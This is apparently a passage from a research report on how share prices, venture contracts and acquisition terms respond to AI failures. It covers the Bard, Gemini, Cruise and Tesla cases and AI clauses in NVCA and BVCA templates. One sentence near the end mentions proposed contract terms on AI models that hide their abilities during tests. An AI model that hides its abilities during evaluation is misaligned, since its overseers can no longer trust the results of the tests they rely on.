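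Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than other companies. The incidents could have caused these problems. But a company already in trouble may cut back on checking its systems, and its shares may be falling anyway, so the trouble could cause both the incident and the fall in share price.

In the study, the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. An industry index often moves several times that much in three days for other reasons, so five incidents are weak evidence that the damage spreads. Until someone repeats the study with more companies, the 21% figure is best treated as describing only the five firms studied.

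### The warning from cyberattacks

Cyberattacks resemble AI failures in many ways. Researchers have spent over two decades studying how share prices respond to cyberattacks, but they still disagree about whether there is a reliable average effect.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 attacks on listed American companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies lost an average of $309 million in market value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. The losses were larger when the attack was severe or was the company's first, and when major outlets such as CNN or the Financial Times covered it.

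Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, covered the same years but reached a different conclusion. They found an average abnormal return of −0.89%, similar to earlier studies. With ordinary tests, this result looked extremely unlikely to be due to chance, but when they corrected the tests for two known biases, it was no longer statistically significant. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the sample as 119 companies, with a three-day window around each attack.

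One bias is that shares become more volatile around an attack, so noise measured in the quiet months beforehand is too low. The other is that companies that suffer attacks tend to resemble one another, and their shares move together. A hundred attacks on similar companies then contain much less independent information than a hundred unrelated events. In simplified form,

noise in the average = (noise in one event ÷ √N) × √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

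where N is the number of events and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between them. Take 100 attacks with three-day noise of 3% each. If they are unrelated, the noise in the average is 0.3%, and a fall of 0.89% is about three times as large. A correlation of just 0.05 raises the noise to 0.73%, and the same fall becomes only 1.2 times the noise.

Maréchal and colleagues did find larger losses from data breaches, which cost companies an average of 1.3% of their value, or $1.9 billion, and from attacks on healthcare companies, which cost them 5.2%. They found no reliable effect for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The losses from data breaches fit the view that investors respond most when the company itself is harmed.

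The losses are also very uneven. The median loss at American companies was $123 million, far below the average for data breaches, so a few very large losses can dominate an average measured in dollars.

Studies of AI failures probably have the same biases, perhaps more severely. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of Allmendinger and colleagues' 1,901 incidents, and these companies' shares often rise and fall together. A sample of 120 AI failures could therefore contain much less information than 120 independent events would, which is a reason to treat the overall result in Song and colleagues' study as promising rather than settled.

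### Alphabet and the telescope

Single cases cannot establish an average effect, but they can help show what investors were reacting to. The best-known case is the fall in Alphabet's share price in February 2023. Google was about to launch Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. Bard's answer in an advertisement wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004.

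Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The S&P 500 fell 1.1%. If Alphabet's shares typically move 1.2% for each 1% move in the market, the abnormal return (the part not explained by the market) was about −6.4%, more than four times the normal daily noise of 1.5%. The shares fell another 4.4% the next day.

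The mistake harmed nobody, gave nobody grounds to sue, and would have cost Google almost nothing to correct. A loss of $100 billion makes sense only if investors saw the mistake as evidence about Google's future profits. Most of Google's profits came from advertising on its search engine.

Investors had other reasons to worry about Alphabet's profits. The day before the fall, Microsoft had announced a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google held its own event in Paris on the day of the fall, and many observers found it lacking in substance. Alphabet's shares had also risen more than 4% the day before the fall, so part of the drop reversed that gain. An event study can't divide the loss between the telescope error, the Paris event and Microsoft's announcement, because all three reached investors within about 24 hours.

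By mid-May, Alphabet's shares were above their price before the mistake, although the S&P 500 was roughly where it had been in early February. The shares had risen sharply after Google presented new AI products at its annual developer conference. Investors saw that Google could compete, whether or not it had made its chatbot more accurate by then.

### Alphabet and the pictures

A year later, Alphabet's Gemini, the successor to Bard, offended people by producing historically inaccurate pictures, including images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms, and by sometimes refusing to depict white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on Thursday 22 February 2024.

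Alphabet's shares rose about 1% on Thursday 22 February, less than the market, and barely moved on Friday. On Monday 26 February they fell 4.4%, a loss of around $80 billion, while the S&P 500 fell 0.4%. The abnormal return that Monday was about −3.9%. A researcher using the usual three-day window centred on Thursday would have missed almost all of the fall.

Investors may have needed the weekend to see how angry people were. The anger could also have cost Alphabet money if users stopped trusting Google to give neutral answers. But much of the commentary was about whether Google could release a good AI product, which had also been the worry the year before.

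The recovery hints that investors had worried more about the quality of Google's AI than about the offence its pictures caused. On 18 March the shares rose more than 4%, passing their price before the fall, after Bloomberg reported that Apple was discussing putting Gemini into the iPhone. The report suggested that an important customer thought Google's AI was good enough to buy, but it did nothing to reduce the offence. The whole episode lasted three weeks, so ordinary noise could also account for part of the recovery.

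### General Motors and the Cruise crash

An AI failure at General Motors (GM) caused serious physical harm. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting how safe its vehicles were.

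GM's shares fell about 2% on the day of Cruise's suspension, while the S&P 500 rose 0.7%. That is an abnormal return of about −3%, or a little over $1 billion of market value. However, GM had withdrawn its profit forecast that same morning because of a strike that was costing it about $200 million a week. The autoworkers' union also extended the strike that day to a Texas factory that makes some of GM's most profitable vehicles. The suspension could therefore explain anywhere from none to all of the fall.

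The date of the crash is no more helpful. Investors knew about the accident, but the dragging did not become public until the suspension three weeks later. GM's shares were falling throughout those weeks because of the strike.

GM's shares rose about 9% on 29 November, after the company announced that it would buy back $10 billion of its shares, raise its dividend by a third and spend much less on Cruise. The buyback was probably the main reason, as it was worth about a quarter of GM's market value. The shares ended the year above their price before the crash.

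This case shows a weakness in using share prices to measure the cost of a failure. Cruise had lost about $700 million in the previous three months, and a company forced to shrink a loss-making business may earn higher profits for the next few years. Investors who had never believed in driverless taxis could have welcomed the cuts. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Investors who did believe in driverless taxis saw GM lose a chance to compete with Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Both groups were reacting to GM's prospects in a new industry, and the pedestrian's injuries mattered to them only because the injuries led a regulator to act.

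### Tesla's verdict and Tesla's launch

On 1 August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly to blame for a 2019 crash in Florida and ordered it to pay $243 million. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle and badly injured her boyfriend.

Tesla's shares fell 1.8% that day, while the S&P 500 fell 1.6% after a weak US jobs report. If Tesla's shares move 1.2 times as much as the market, the abnormal return was almost zero. They usually move more than that, which would make the abnormal return slightly positive.

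The $243 million verdict was large for a single crash, but it was only about 0.02% of Tesla's market value of about $1 trillion. Even if investors had concluded from the verdict that Tesla would certainly make ten similar payments, the loss would have been about 0.2% of Tesla's value, far too small to detect in one day's trading. Investors may also have expected Tesla to win on appeal. An event study of a company this size can't show whether investors took the verdict into account.

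A few weeks earlier, investors had given more weight to Tesla's progress than to its errors. The company launched a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025. Passengers soon posted videos of the cars making mistakes, such as driving in the wrong lane, and the federal road safety regulator contacted Tesla about them. Tesla's shares rose 8% on the first trading day after the launch and fell about 2% the next day. The first day's rise added more than $80 billion to the company's market value, over 300 times the amount of the verdict.

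| Event | Share price | S&P 500 | Abnormal return (sensitivity of 1.2) | Other news at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard's telescope error, 8 February 2023 | −7.7% | −1.1% | −6.4% | Microsoft's new Bing |
| Fall after Gemini's pictures, 26 February 2024 | −4.4% | −0.4% | −3.9% | Doubts about Google's AI products |
| California suspends Cruise, 24 October 2023 | about −2% | +0.7% | about −3% | Strike, withdrawn profit forecast |
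| Autopilot verdict, 1 August 2025 | −1.8% | −1.6% | +0.1% | Weak jobs report |

Ranking the four cases by share-price fall almost reverses their ranking by harm. The telescope error hurt nobody but came with the biggest fall, and the crash that killed someone came with none. Four cases chosen for their fame can't prove a rule, and investors had known for years about the crash behind the verdict. Still, the pattern is some evidence against the view that share prices measure harm.

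### Larger falls when nothing failed

In early February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, released a tool for legal work such as reviewing documents and sorting non-disclosure agreements. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, fell roughly 13–16% on 3 February. Johannesson and colleagues interpret these falls as investors reassessing how well these companies could compete.

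None of the three companies had suffered an AI failure, and the tool that frightened their investors appeared to work. Yet their shares fell about twice as much as Alphabet's did after Bard's mistake, and many times more than the 0.89% average fall after a cyberattack. Some software shares had been falling before the launch, so the tool may have sped up an existing decline.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds a more regular version of this effect. It compares companies whose shares move closely with AI stocks to those whose shares do not, from five days before a major AI model's release to ten days after. The first group outperformed the second by more around releases than at other times, although a substantial part of its advantage built up gradually between them.

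Even opinions about AI began to move shares that month. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* (2026) quotes Adam Mendelsohn, who runs an advisory firm, urging companies to explain in detail how they will manage AI before a story about their whole industry takes hold. The article also cites an analysis by the public relations firm Burson that found companies with the strongest reputations earn nearly 5% more in unexpected returns. Burson has an interest in that result because it sells reputation management, and successful companies tend to have good reputations anyway.

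Competitors' releases make failures harder to study. If a company's chatbot misbehaves in the same week that a competitor releases a better model, both events push the first company's shares down, and a researcher may blame the failure for the whole fall. Bard's mistake is an example. Researchers could leave out failures that happened close to a major release, but new models now appear so often that they would lose much of their sample.

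This evidence best fits the view that investors punish AI failures only when they hurt the company itself. Investors reacted strongly when a failure threatened a company's main business, and hardly at all when a court ordered a modest payment over a death. They also seem to treat some failures mainly as evidence about which companies are ahead. These reactions give companies a reason to avoid embarrassing mistakes in public demonstrations but much less reason to prevent rare accidents, and they may push companies to release products sooner.

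A fair test would compare failures that reveal equally little about a company's technical ability but hurt different people, such as a leak of customers' records and a leak of strangers' photographs. It would need many more cases than anyone has used so far. With three-day noise of 2.6%, researchers would need more than 200 independent failures of each kind to detect a difference of half a percentage point. If shares fell just as far when strangers were the victims, that would count against the view that investors punish only harm that also hurts the company.

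## What venture investors write into AI deals

Investors in a private startup can ask for safety terms in the contract, and they have the most bargaining power before they invest.

A deal usually starts with a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price and the main rights. Only a few of its clauses, such as confidentiality, are binding. Lawyers then write the binding agreements. In the United States, a stock purchase agreement records the sale of the shares and what the company has told investors about itself. An investors' rights agreement governs much of what happens after the sale, and other documents cover voting and the resale of shares.

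Few lawyers write venture deal documents from scratch. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American industry group, publishes free templates. The law firm Foley & Lardner calls them the industry benchmark in *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025). The British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association (BVCA), now called UK Private Capital, publishes British templates. Companies and investors can change any clause, but the templates show what investors' lawyers think is worth asking for in an ordinary deal.

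### Four ways to ask for a safety test

An investor that wants a startup to test its medical chatbot properly could ask for a representation (in Britain, a warranty) that the startup has already done so. If the investor learns before paying that the statement is false, it can usually refuse to go ahead. If it learns after paying, it can claim damages.

Investors rarely bring such claims. A note in NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024) says venture investors "do not expect to sue portfolio companies or their founders" over honest mistakes. In Britain, the BVCA removed the minimum claim size from its form in 2023 because claims by investors "remain uncommon", according to Marriott Harrison's *BVCA model documents for early stage investments updated* (2023).

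One reason is that the investor would be suing a company it partly owns. If it holds 20% of the shares and wins $2 million, $400,000 of that is in effect its own money, and the startup has $2 million less to spend on fixing the chatbot. Suing the founders would avoid this problem, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that under the British form, only the company has given warranties since 2023. Shoosmiths' *BVCA one year on from introducing the new model documents* reports that most early-stage deals still required warranties from founders, despite an 11% fall in the firm's deals in which both the company and its founders gave them. Shoosmiths expects founders who give warranties to disclose more because they have something to lose.

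Representations in a venture deal serve mainly to make the startup disclose problems. The startup lists any exceptions in a schedule attached to the contract, and investors cannot later sue over anything listed there. A startup that had never tested its chatbot would have to admit it before the investor paid, which could be useful even if nobody went to court.

The investor could also ask for a covenant, a promise about what the startup will do. NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) includes an optional covenant on cybersecurity. Within 180 days, the company must use "commercially reasonable efforts" to find its sensitive data, restrict access to it, assess the risks and put safeguards in place. A lawyer could quickly adapt this into a covenant on AI testing. If the startup broke it, the investor could seek damages or an order to comply. But skipping a test causes the investor no financial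 loss until something goes wrong, so damages would be hard to prove.

Information rights would let the investor ask for the test results. Under the American form, large investors receive financial statements and the annual budget, and they can inspect the company's books and question its officers. But the company can withhold anything it reasonably considers a trade secret or confidential, which could easily include the results of internal safety tests. Investors also give up their right under Delaware law to inspect the company's records. An investor could challenge a refusal, but would first have to know that the information existed. Because investors promise confidentiality, they usually cannot warn anyone else about what they find.

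Finally, investors can hold back some of the money. In a deal with tranches, or instalments, an investor might pay $5 million up front and another $5 million when the company reaches a milestone. If the company misses it, the investor can keep the second $5 million without going to court. NVCA added this arrangement to its model purchase agreement in October 2025. The contract can also allow extra time, a smaller payment or a new negotiation after a missed milestone.

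A milestone needs a clear test and someone to judge it. Investors often want to decide for themselves whether the company has met it, but founders fear that an investor will use that power to back out. According to *Milestone Money* (Kapen, 2025), the NVCA form suggests having the board or an outside party confirm the result. An independent laboratory could confirm the result of a safety test.

Milestones can also make a company less careful. One of Foley & Lardner's example milestones is $10 million in annual recurring revenue. A startup close to that target and short of cash has a reason to release its chatbot before it has finished testing, because a delay could cost it $5 million of funding.

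Investors in drug companies have for years paid in tranches, commonly tied to the stages of regulatory approval. A company cannot sell a new drug until a regulator accepts that it is safe and effective, so even investors who care only about profit want to see the safety results. Most AI products need no such approval, which leaves investors in a chatbot with no official test to tie their money to and less reason to want one.

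### What the AI clauses cover

By April 2024 NVCA had added an optional representation on generative AI to its purchase agreement. The company states that it follows the law and its licences when it uses generative AI tools. It also states that it does not put secrets or sensitive personal data into tools that will train on them, and that it has not used AI in a way it believes would weaken its ownership of important intellectual property. (The last point matters because content made entirely by AI may not qualify for copyright.)

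The British form has covered AI since its February 2025 edition, according to UK Private Capital's *Model Documents for Early Stage Investments* (2025). The warranties in the BVCA's *Subscription Agreement* apply to all kinds of AI and cover the products a company sells.

| What the company states | Form | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| It follows laws, licences and agreements when using generative AI | NVCA | Legal compliance |
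| It keeps secrets and sensitive data out of tools that train on them | NVCA | Data rights |
| It has not knowingly weakened its ownership of key intellectual property | NVCA | Ownership |
| It complies with AI and data protection law and has the necessary approvals | BVCA | Legal compliance |
| It follows the licences for other companies' AI products | BVCA | Legal compliance |
| It follows the licences for its training data, including data collected from websites | BVCA | Data rights |
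| It keeps records that can explain its AI systems' decisions | BVCA | Governance |
| It has policies to prevent inaccurate, biased or harmful results and to ensure human oversight | BVCA | Governance, aimed at model behaviour |

Only the last row covers how an AI system behaves. A startup could truthfully make all three American statements and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

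The British warranty on harmful results is also weaker than a promise that no such results will occur. The company states only that it has, and complies with, "appropriate policies and procedures" to ensure that its AI systems do not produce inaccurate or biased results. *Part 1* (2026) of a guide for startups by Orrick, a law firm that helped to draft the British forms, describes the warranty as a requirement that the systems do not produce such results. If its chatbot harmed a patient, the company could argue that it had suitable policies and followed them. The investor could reply that policies that failed to prevent the harm were not appropriate, but that case would be harder to win than one under a warranty that the chatbot was safe.

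None of these AI clauses requires alignment work, testing before release or a safety budget. The British warranty on legal compliance comes closest, because it covers any conformity assessments the company needs. These are checks that the EU AI Act requires for some high-risk systems. The American investors' rights agreement has an optional list of seven policies for a company to adopt, on subjects such as cybersecurity, harassment and the management of spare cash, but none of them is about AI.

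The British form also lets the parties limit the statement on legal compliance to what the company is aware of. Orrick takes this to include what the company should know. Even so, a startup that has never looked for problems may have less to disclose than one that tests its model thoroughly.

Day Pitney, another law firm, advises startups on how to meet the American clause in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024). It recommends that they adopt a policy on AI tools, record how staff use them, block unapproved ones, and get similar promises from their software suppliers. These steps could prevent a costly leak of trade secrets, but they would not make the startup's own AI product safer.

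Investors can add a demanding AI term quickly when they have a legal reason to. In January 2025, US rules began to restrict investment in certain Chinese-linked work on AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Foley & Lardner reports that by October, the template purchase agreement had the startup confirm that it did no such work. Investors who funded such work could break the law, so the risk fell on them as well as on the startup.

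### The promises of 2023

Some investors have publicly promised to ask for more than the standard forms require. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a coalition of investors and technology executives, published voluntary commitments on AI with feedback from the US Commerce Department. Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reports that 35 investors signed up, including General Catalyst, Lux Capital, Bain Capital and Mayfield. One of RIL's founders, Hemant Taneja, runs General Catalyst.

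The commitments had five parts: making responsible AI part of how a company is run, being open about how it builds its systems, forecasting risks and benefits, testing for safety, and continuing to improve. They went further than the contracts because signatories pledged to "audit and test to ensure product safety" (quoted in InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*).

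In Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023), RIL's advisers argued that responsible AI use was in startups' own interest, because investors and buyers would not want to put money into a startup that couldn't guarantee it. But if investors already avoided such startups, they would have little need for a pledge. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* gives another motive, to head off regulation that some investors feared would reduce their returns.

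Responsible Innovation Labs called the protocol an "accountability mechanism" in its project plan. But the draft that Axios described before the launch asked venture firms only to consider the commitments when examining a company, and to encourage the companies they had invested in to do the same. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler later reported more than 100 signatories and expected them to ask startups for risk forecasts, testing plans and evidence of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Neither Axios nor Lowenstein Sandler mentions any checks on whether signatories did this or penalties for those who did not.

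The MacArthur Foundation has since given RIL a grant for its general running costs and cites the AI commitments as an example of its work. The grant shows that RIL still had a backer, but it doesn't show that any startup did more testing. Two years after the launch, the American list of recommended policies did not include the pledge to test.

Individual firms have made promises too. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* asks investors to consider how each investment affects free and open societies, and to keep technology out of the hands of adversaries and criminals. These principles are also voluntary and focus more on misuse and national security than on mistakes made by a company's AI.

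### Can founders simply refuse?

Investors in AI may leave out safety terms because they are afraid of losing the deal. If several funds want to invest in the same startup, its founders can choose the one that asks for the least.

Some evidence suggests that investors hold back for this reason. Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* describes how Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines, left for Meta after investors had put $2 billion into the company. Axios suggests that investors could ask for a way out if key people leave, but warns that tougher terms may clash with venture capital's "founder friendly" culture. If investors are reluctant to protect themselves against losing key people, they will probably be more reluctant to demand tests that mainly protect people outside the deal. The terms of Tulloch's departure are not public, which limits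 what this example can show.

But competition cannot be the whole explanation, because founders also gain from a precaution that makes their company more valuable. Suppose that after a deal, the founders own 80% of a startup and the investor owns 20%. A testing programme would cost the company $2 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm.

| | Company would bear all the harm | Company would bear a fifth of it |
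|---|---|---|
| Expected loss the company avoids | $5 million | $1 million |
| Change in the company's value | +$3 million | −$1 million |
| Founders' share of the change | +$2.4 million | −$0.8 million |
| Investor's share of the change | +$0.6 million | −$0.2 million |

If the company would bear all the harm, the founders should welcome the tests however many investors are competing. If it would bear only a fifth, the tests would leave both founders and investors poorer. An investor who still wanted them would have to pay the founders $800,000 more for the same shares, or lose the deal to a rival who offers the ordinary price without asking for tests. So competition mainly rules out safety terms that protect other people, as one would expect if markets penalize companies only for harm the companies themselves bear.

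Competition matters more when founders and investors disagree about the risk. Founders who think the danger is imaginary will see the tests as a $2 million cost with no benefit, even if the investor is right that testing would pay for itself. Founders may also refuse a good term because it would slow them down or give an outsider a say over their product.

Founders can also negotiate the wording. In *Part 2* (2026) of its guide, Orrick calls the model AI warranties too extensive and advises startups to narrow them where appropriate. It adds that a startup might do better to accept a warranty and disclose its problems, because arguing over the wording could make investors think it has ignored the risks.

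### Influence after the deal

An investor can still press for safety after the deal if the contract has no clause on AI. NVCA's form requires the company's board to approve its annual budget, so an investor with a board seat could argue each year for more testing.

However, the rest of the board can outvote a single director. Venture firms don't usually control the companies they invest in, although together they may own a majority of the shares. According to Davis Polk's *BVCA updates its model documents*, the British model documents now also let a board withhold commercially sensitive material from directors appointed by investors. This is meant to protect startups whose investors also compete with them, but a board could use it to withhold an embarrassing test result.

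A startup that spends more than it earns will have to raise money again, which gives its investors more power. The American form gives large investors the right to buy a share of most new stock the company issues, and NVCA notes that this strengthens those investors' position in later negotiations. If an existing investor who knows the company well decides not to buy, new investors are likely to ask why.

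This threat works best on a company struggling to raise money. A popular AI startup can replace a worried investor, and that investor may not want to give up its share of a fast-growing company. Bliss and Flannery's study of banks is another reason for caution, since it found little evidence that managers' routine decisions followed what investors thought of them.

### What private contracts hide

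Signed venture contracts are rarely public, and investors often put special terms in separate side letters. Some of these contracts or letters may already require safety tests that the standard forms leave out. Outsiders also can't see which deals investors turned down, or got at a lower price, because a product seemed unsafe. Orrick mentions complicated price adjustments in some early AI deals, but attributes them to the difficulty of valuing companies in a new market.

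The standard forms fit best with the view that markets punish a company only for harm that also hurts the company. Most of the AI clauses protect the startup's data, its ownership of what it makes and its compliance with the law, all of which affect the value of the investor's shares. The British warranty on harmful results and RIL's commitments also give some support to the view that markets reward the appearance of governance, since a company or a fund could satisfy them largely by producing documents.

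Law firms could test this without naming their clients. Shoosmiths has already counted how often founders give warranties in its own deals. A firm could likewise record how often AI contracts require safety tests, whether funding depends on the results, and whether a bad result changed the price or stopped the deal. If investors often held back money until a product passed tests for harm to people who could not sue the company, that would be strong evidence that investors penalize companies for risks beyond the investors' own losses.

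## Whether acquirers pay less for companies with unsafe AI

A buyer that acquires a whole startup can claim against the former owners, whereas a venture investor who sues a startup is suing a company it partly owns. The buyer needs that protection because it usually takes on the startup's legal liabilities, including those for harm that its AI system has already done but nobody has noticed. Buyers therefore have good reason to look for AI problems before they pay.

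### From a discovered risk to the price

A buyer typically makes an offer, investigates the company (due diligence) and then signs a purchase agreement. The sale often closes weeks or months later.

Suppose a buyer has offered $200 million for a company that sells a medical chatbot. During due diligence, the buyer estimates a 15% chance that the chatbot's past advice will lead to a $40 million liability. The expected loss is 15% of $40 million, or $6 million, so the buyer could lower its offer to $194 million. The sellers may refuse if they think the chance is smaller, or if a rival bidder hasn't noticed the risk.

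The two sides could instead put part of the price in escrow, where a third party holds it for a fixed period and pays the buyer if the loss occurs. A $20 million escrow would cover half of the liability, which is worth $3 million to the buyer on average. The buyer should still want $3 million off the price for the uncovered half.

This assumes that the claim arrives before the escrow ends. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026) analyses more than 160 agreements to buy midsize private companies. In deals without insurance, the median escrow was 10% of the price ($20 million here) and lasted 12 months. If only 40% of such claims surface within a year, the escrow is worth $1.2 million to the buyer, who should want $4.8 million off the price. The law firm Reed Smith recommends separate escrows of 18 to 24 months for AI risks.

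The sellers could also give a special indemnity, a promise to repay the buyer for a particular loss.

| Protection for the buyer | Expected loss it covers | Discount the buyer should still want |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6 million |
| $20 million escrow that lasts long enough | $3 million | $3 million |
| $20 million escrow that catches 40% of claims | $1.2 million | $4.8 million |
| $40 million indemnity from sellers who can pay | $6 million | $0 |

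An indemnity is useful when the buyer and seller disagree about the risk. A seller who sees a 1% chance of having to pay out a $40 million indemnity expects it to cost $400,000, and so should prefer it to a $6 million price cut. A seller who privately knows that the chance is 15% expects it to cost $6 million, as much as the price cut. Willingness to give the indemnity therefore signals safety and, unlike a policy document, is expensive for careless sellers to fake.

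Buyers can also ask for stronger representations. In Seyfarth's survey, the median agreement without insurance gave the buyer 15 months to claim over a false statement and capped most claims at 10% of the price. The law firm Skadden says buyers may ask to treat some AI representations as "fundamental", which gives the buyer more time to claim and a higher cap. Skadden also describes earnouts, in which the buyer pays part of the price only if the AI business later meets targets. Like a venture milestone, an earnout based on revenue can encourage a company to release a product too early.

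The buyer can also protect itself between signing and closing. Reed Smith suggests letting the buyer test the company's AI systems in that period, with repairs, a lower price or cancellation of the deal if the results are bad. Haynes Boone's *Addressing AI Risks in Merger and Acquisition Transactions* (2026) offers a sample clause that stops the company from materially changing its AI systems before closing without the buyer's consent. The clause protects the buyer from surprises, but the company would also need consent to make a major safety fix.

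With so many tools available, the announced price can be misleading. If the sellers of the chatbot company gave a full indemnity, the price would still be $200 million, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that the buyer had ignored the risk.

### When an insurer takes the sellers' place

In many deals, representation and warranty insurance shifts most of the responsibility for the sellers' false statements to an insurer, which compensates the buyer. Seyfarth found this insurance in about 62% of deals, up from 53% a year earlier. The policies typically cover losses of up to 10% of the price, according to Timothy Grosso of the insurer Euclid Transactional in *Managing transactional risk* (Financier Worldwide, 2026).

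This insurance is little help with the chatbot liability, because insurers usually exclude problems that the buyer already knows about. David Seno, an insurance broker on the same panel, said that insurers also cover a representation only to the extent that the buyer has investigated it, so a buyer can't secure coverage by not looking. If the buyer runs out of time, the insurer can exclude the subject until the buyer finishes investigating it.

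The insurance weakens sellers' reason to be careful. In insured deals, the median cap on what sellers could owe was 0.3% of the price. On a $200 million sale, that is $600,000, compared with $20 million in an uninsured deal. Buyers can usually recover more from sellers who commit fraud, but sellers who never tested their chatbot and honestly believed it was safe would lose very little. Hilary Weiss of the insurer Liberty GTS told the panel that this raises a question of moral hazard.

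MoFo's *M&A Annual Review 2025* says some insurers that cover acquisitions are asking for more detail about data sources and model governance, and that some of them are beginning to consider AI exclusions. Foley Hoag's *M&AI* reports that exclusions have started to appear in these policies, which are separate from ordinary business insurance, where AI exclusions are also appearing. If exclusions became more common in acquisition policies, buyers would bear more of the risk and have more reason to ask for a discount.

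The panel disagreed about how well buyers investigate AI. Seno said buyers still fall short, but Grosso had not generally seen this. Marc Sherman of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal thought AI was too new for anyone to have an established method. Several panellists said large claims still come mainly from familiar problems, such as inaccurate financial statements. Insurers may therefore have few AI claims from which to judge the risk.

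### What buyers ask about

Most of the advice on buying AI companies concerns data, ownership and legal compliance. Haynes Boone lists twelve AI risks for buyers. Two of them, inaccurate outputs and biased decisions, concern what an AI system does. The other ten include leaks of confidential information, disputes over intellectual property, dependence on suppliers and staff misuse of AI tools. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Optimizing AI Investments* (2025) also emphasizes intellectual property and privacy.

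Buyers have a direct financial reason for these priorities. If a company had no right to use its training data, the buyer could face lawsuits and might be unable to use the model it had bought.

Skadden includes model safety among the subjects that may deserve stronger protection. However, the representation it describes covers only whether the seller's disclosures about safety are accurate, so a seller who admitted that its model was dangerous would satisfy it. Reed Smith goes further and recommends that sellers confirm they have tested higher-risk systems for bias, safety and performance. Some lawyers now propose contract terms on AI models that hide their abilities during tests.

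Even a buyer that thoroughly investigated a model's behaviour would lower its offer only by the amount it expected to pay for harm. Suppose the medical chatbot has a 15% chance of causing $200 million in harm to patients, and the company would have to pay $40 million of that. The expected harm is $30 million, but the buyer would still lower its offer by only $6 million.

Law firms' guidance shows which terms lawyers recommend but not how often buyers get them, and the firms publish it partly to attract clients. The few available counts provide little information about safety. Bloomberg Law's *Where AI Deal Terms Are Emerging in M&A Agreements* (2024) found 73 clauses mentioning artificial intelligence in publicly filed deals from the first seven months of 2024, compared with around 55 in each of the previous three years. Some of these clauses may have nothing to do with safety. Seyfarth's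 main findings for 2026 include no AI terms. By contrast, the law firm Whiteford reports that 89% of surveyed deals had a representation on privacy and cybersecurity.

AI may be making sellers less willing to make promises about cybersecurity. Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), which summarises a study by the deal services company SRS Acquiom, reports that sellers gave cybersecurity representations significantly less often in 2025. Fasken suggests that sellers may be worried about AI's effect on cyber risk. A buyer who accepts a deal without such a promise takes on more risk, but Fasken does not say whether these buyers paid less.

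### Where the 15–30% discount comes from

Badr (2026), in *AI Vulnerability in M&A Due Diligence*, writes that unaddressed regulatory, privacy and technical risks can reduce an AI company's valuation by 15–30%, a widely repeated figure that suggests buyers already pay much less for companies with these risks. Badr, who works for the valuation software company Valutico, takes the figure from *AI Business Valuation Model*, a guide for founders by FE International, which advises founders on selling their companies.

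According to FE International, uncertain compliance with regulation may lead to a discount of up to 30%, weak control over data often leads to one of 20% or more, and falling behind technically risks one of 15% or more. The 15–30% range seems to combine the smallest and largest of these figures, but it is not meaningful because 15% is the minimum discount for one problem and 30% is the maximum for another. FE International does not say which deals it examined or how it calculated these figures.

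FE International's only example of a discount is an anonymous maker of consumer AI products that lost 25% of its valuation. In one place, it blames new European privacy rules and a lack of controls for explaining the AI's decisions. Elsewhere, it describes what appears to be the same company and blames unclear data rights and poor compliance documents. It also describes a healthcare data company whose valuation rose 2.3-fold after it obtained exclusive datasets and passed European privacy audits, but doesn't separate the effect of the audits from that of the datasets.

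Discounts of 15–30% look too large for an ordinary liability. On a $200 million company, they would come to $30–60 million. A buyer worried about a $40 million liability would have to think it 75% likely to justify even the smaller discount, and the larger one exceeds the whole liability. Discounts this large make more sense when a problem threatens the business itself, for example if regulators might ban its main product.

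Badr adds that the discounts stack. If all three of FE International's figures applied in turn, a company would keep 70% × 80% × 85% of its value, or about 48%. Discounts that large should be easy to document, but neither Badr nor FE International names a company that sold at one.

FE International's 15–30% range is best read as a sales adviser's rule of thumb, mostly about regulation, data and competition. The technical risk is that competitors will overtake the company's model, which could also happen to a safe model. FE International lists model bias among the factors that can cause the reduction but gives no separate figure for it, so the range is not an estimate of the discount for unsafe AI.

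Another statistic has changed meaning in a similar way. The consultancy Bain & Company surveyed more than 300 executives and reported that one in five strategic dealmakers had walked away from a deal because of AI's expected impact on the target's business. Badr's summary calls these "AI-related concerns", which could easily include safety. Bain's wording fits commercial worries, such as a buyer rejecting a translation agency because AI might take its customers. The figure also counts dealmakers who have abandoned a deal, so it does not mean that one in five deals collapsed.

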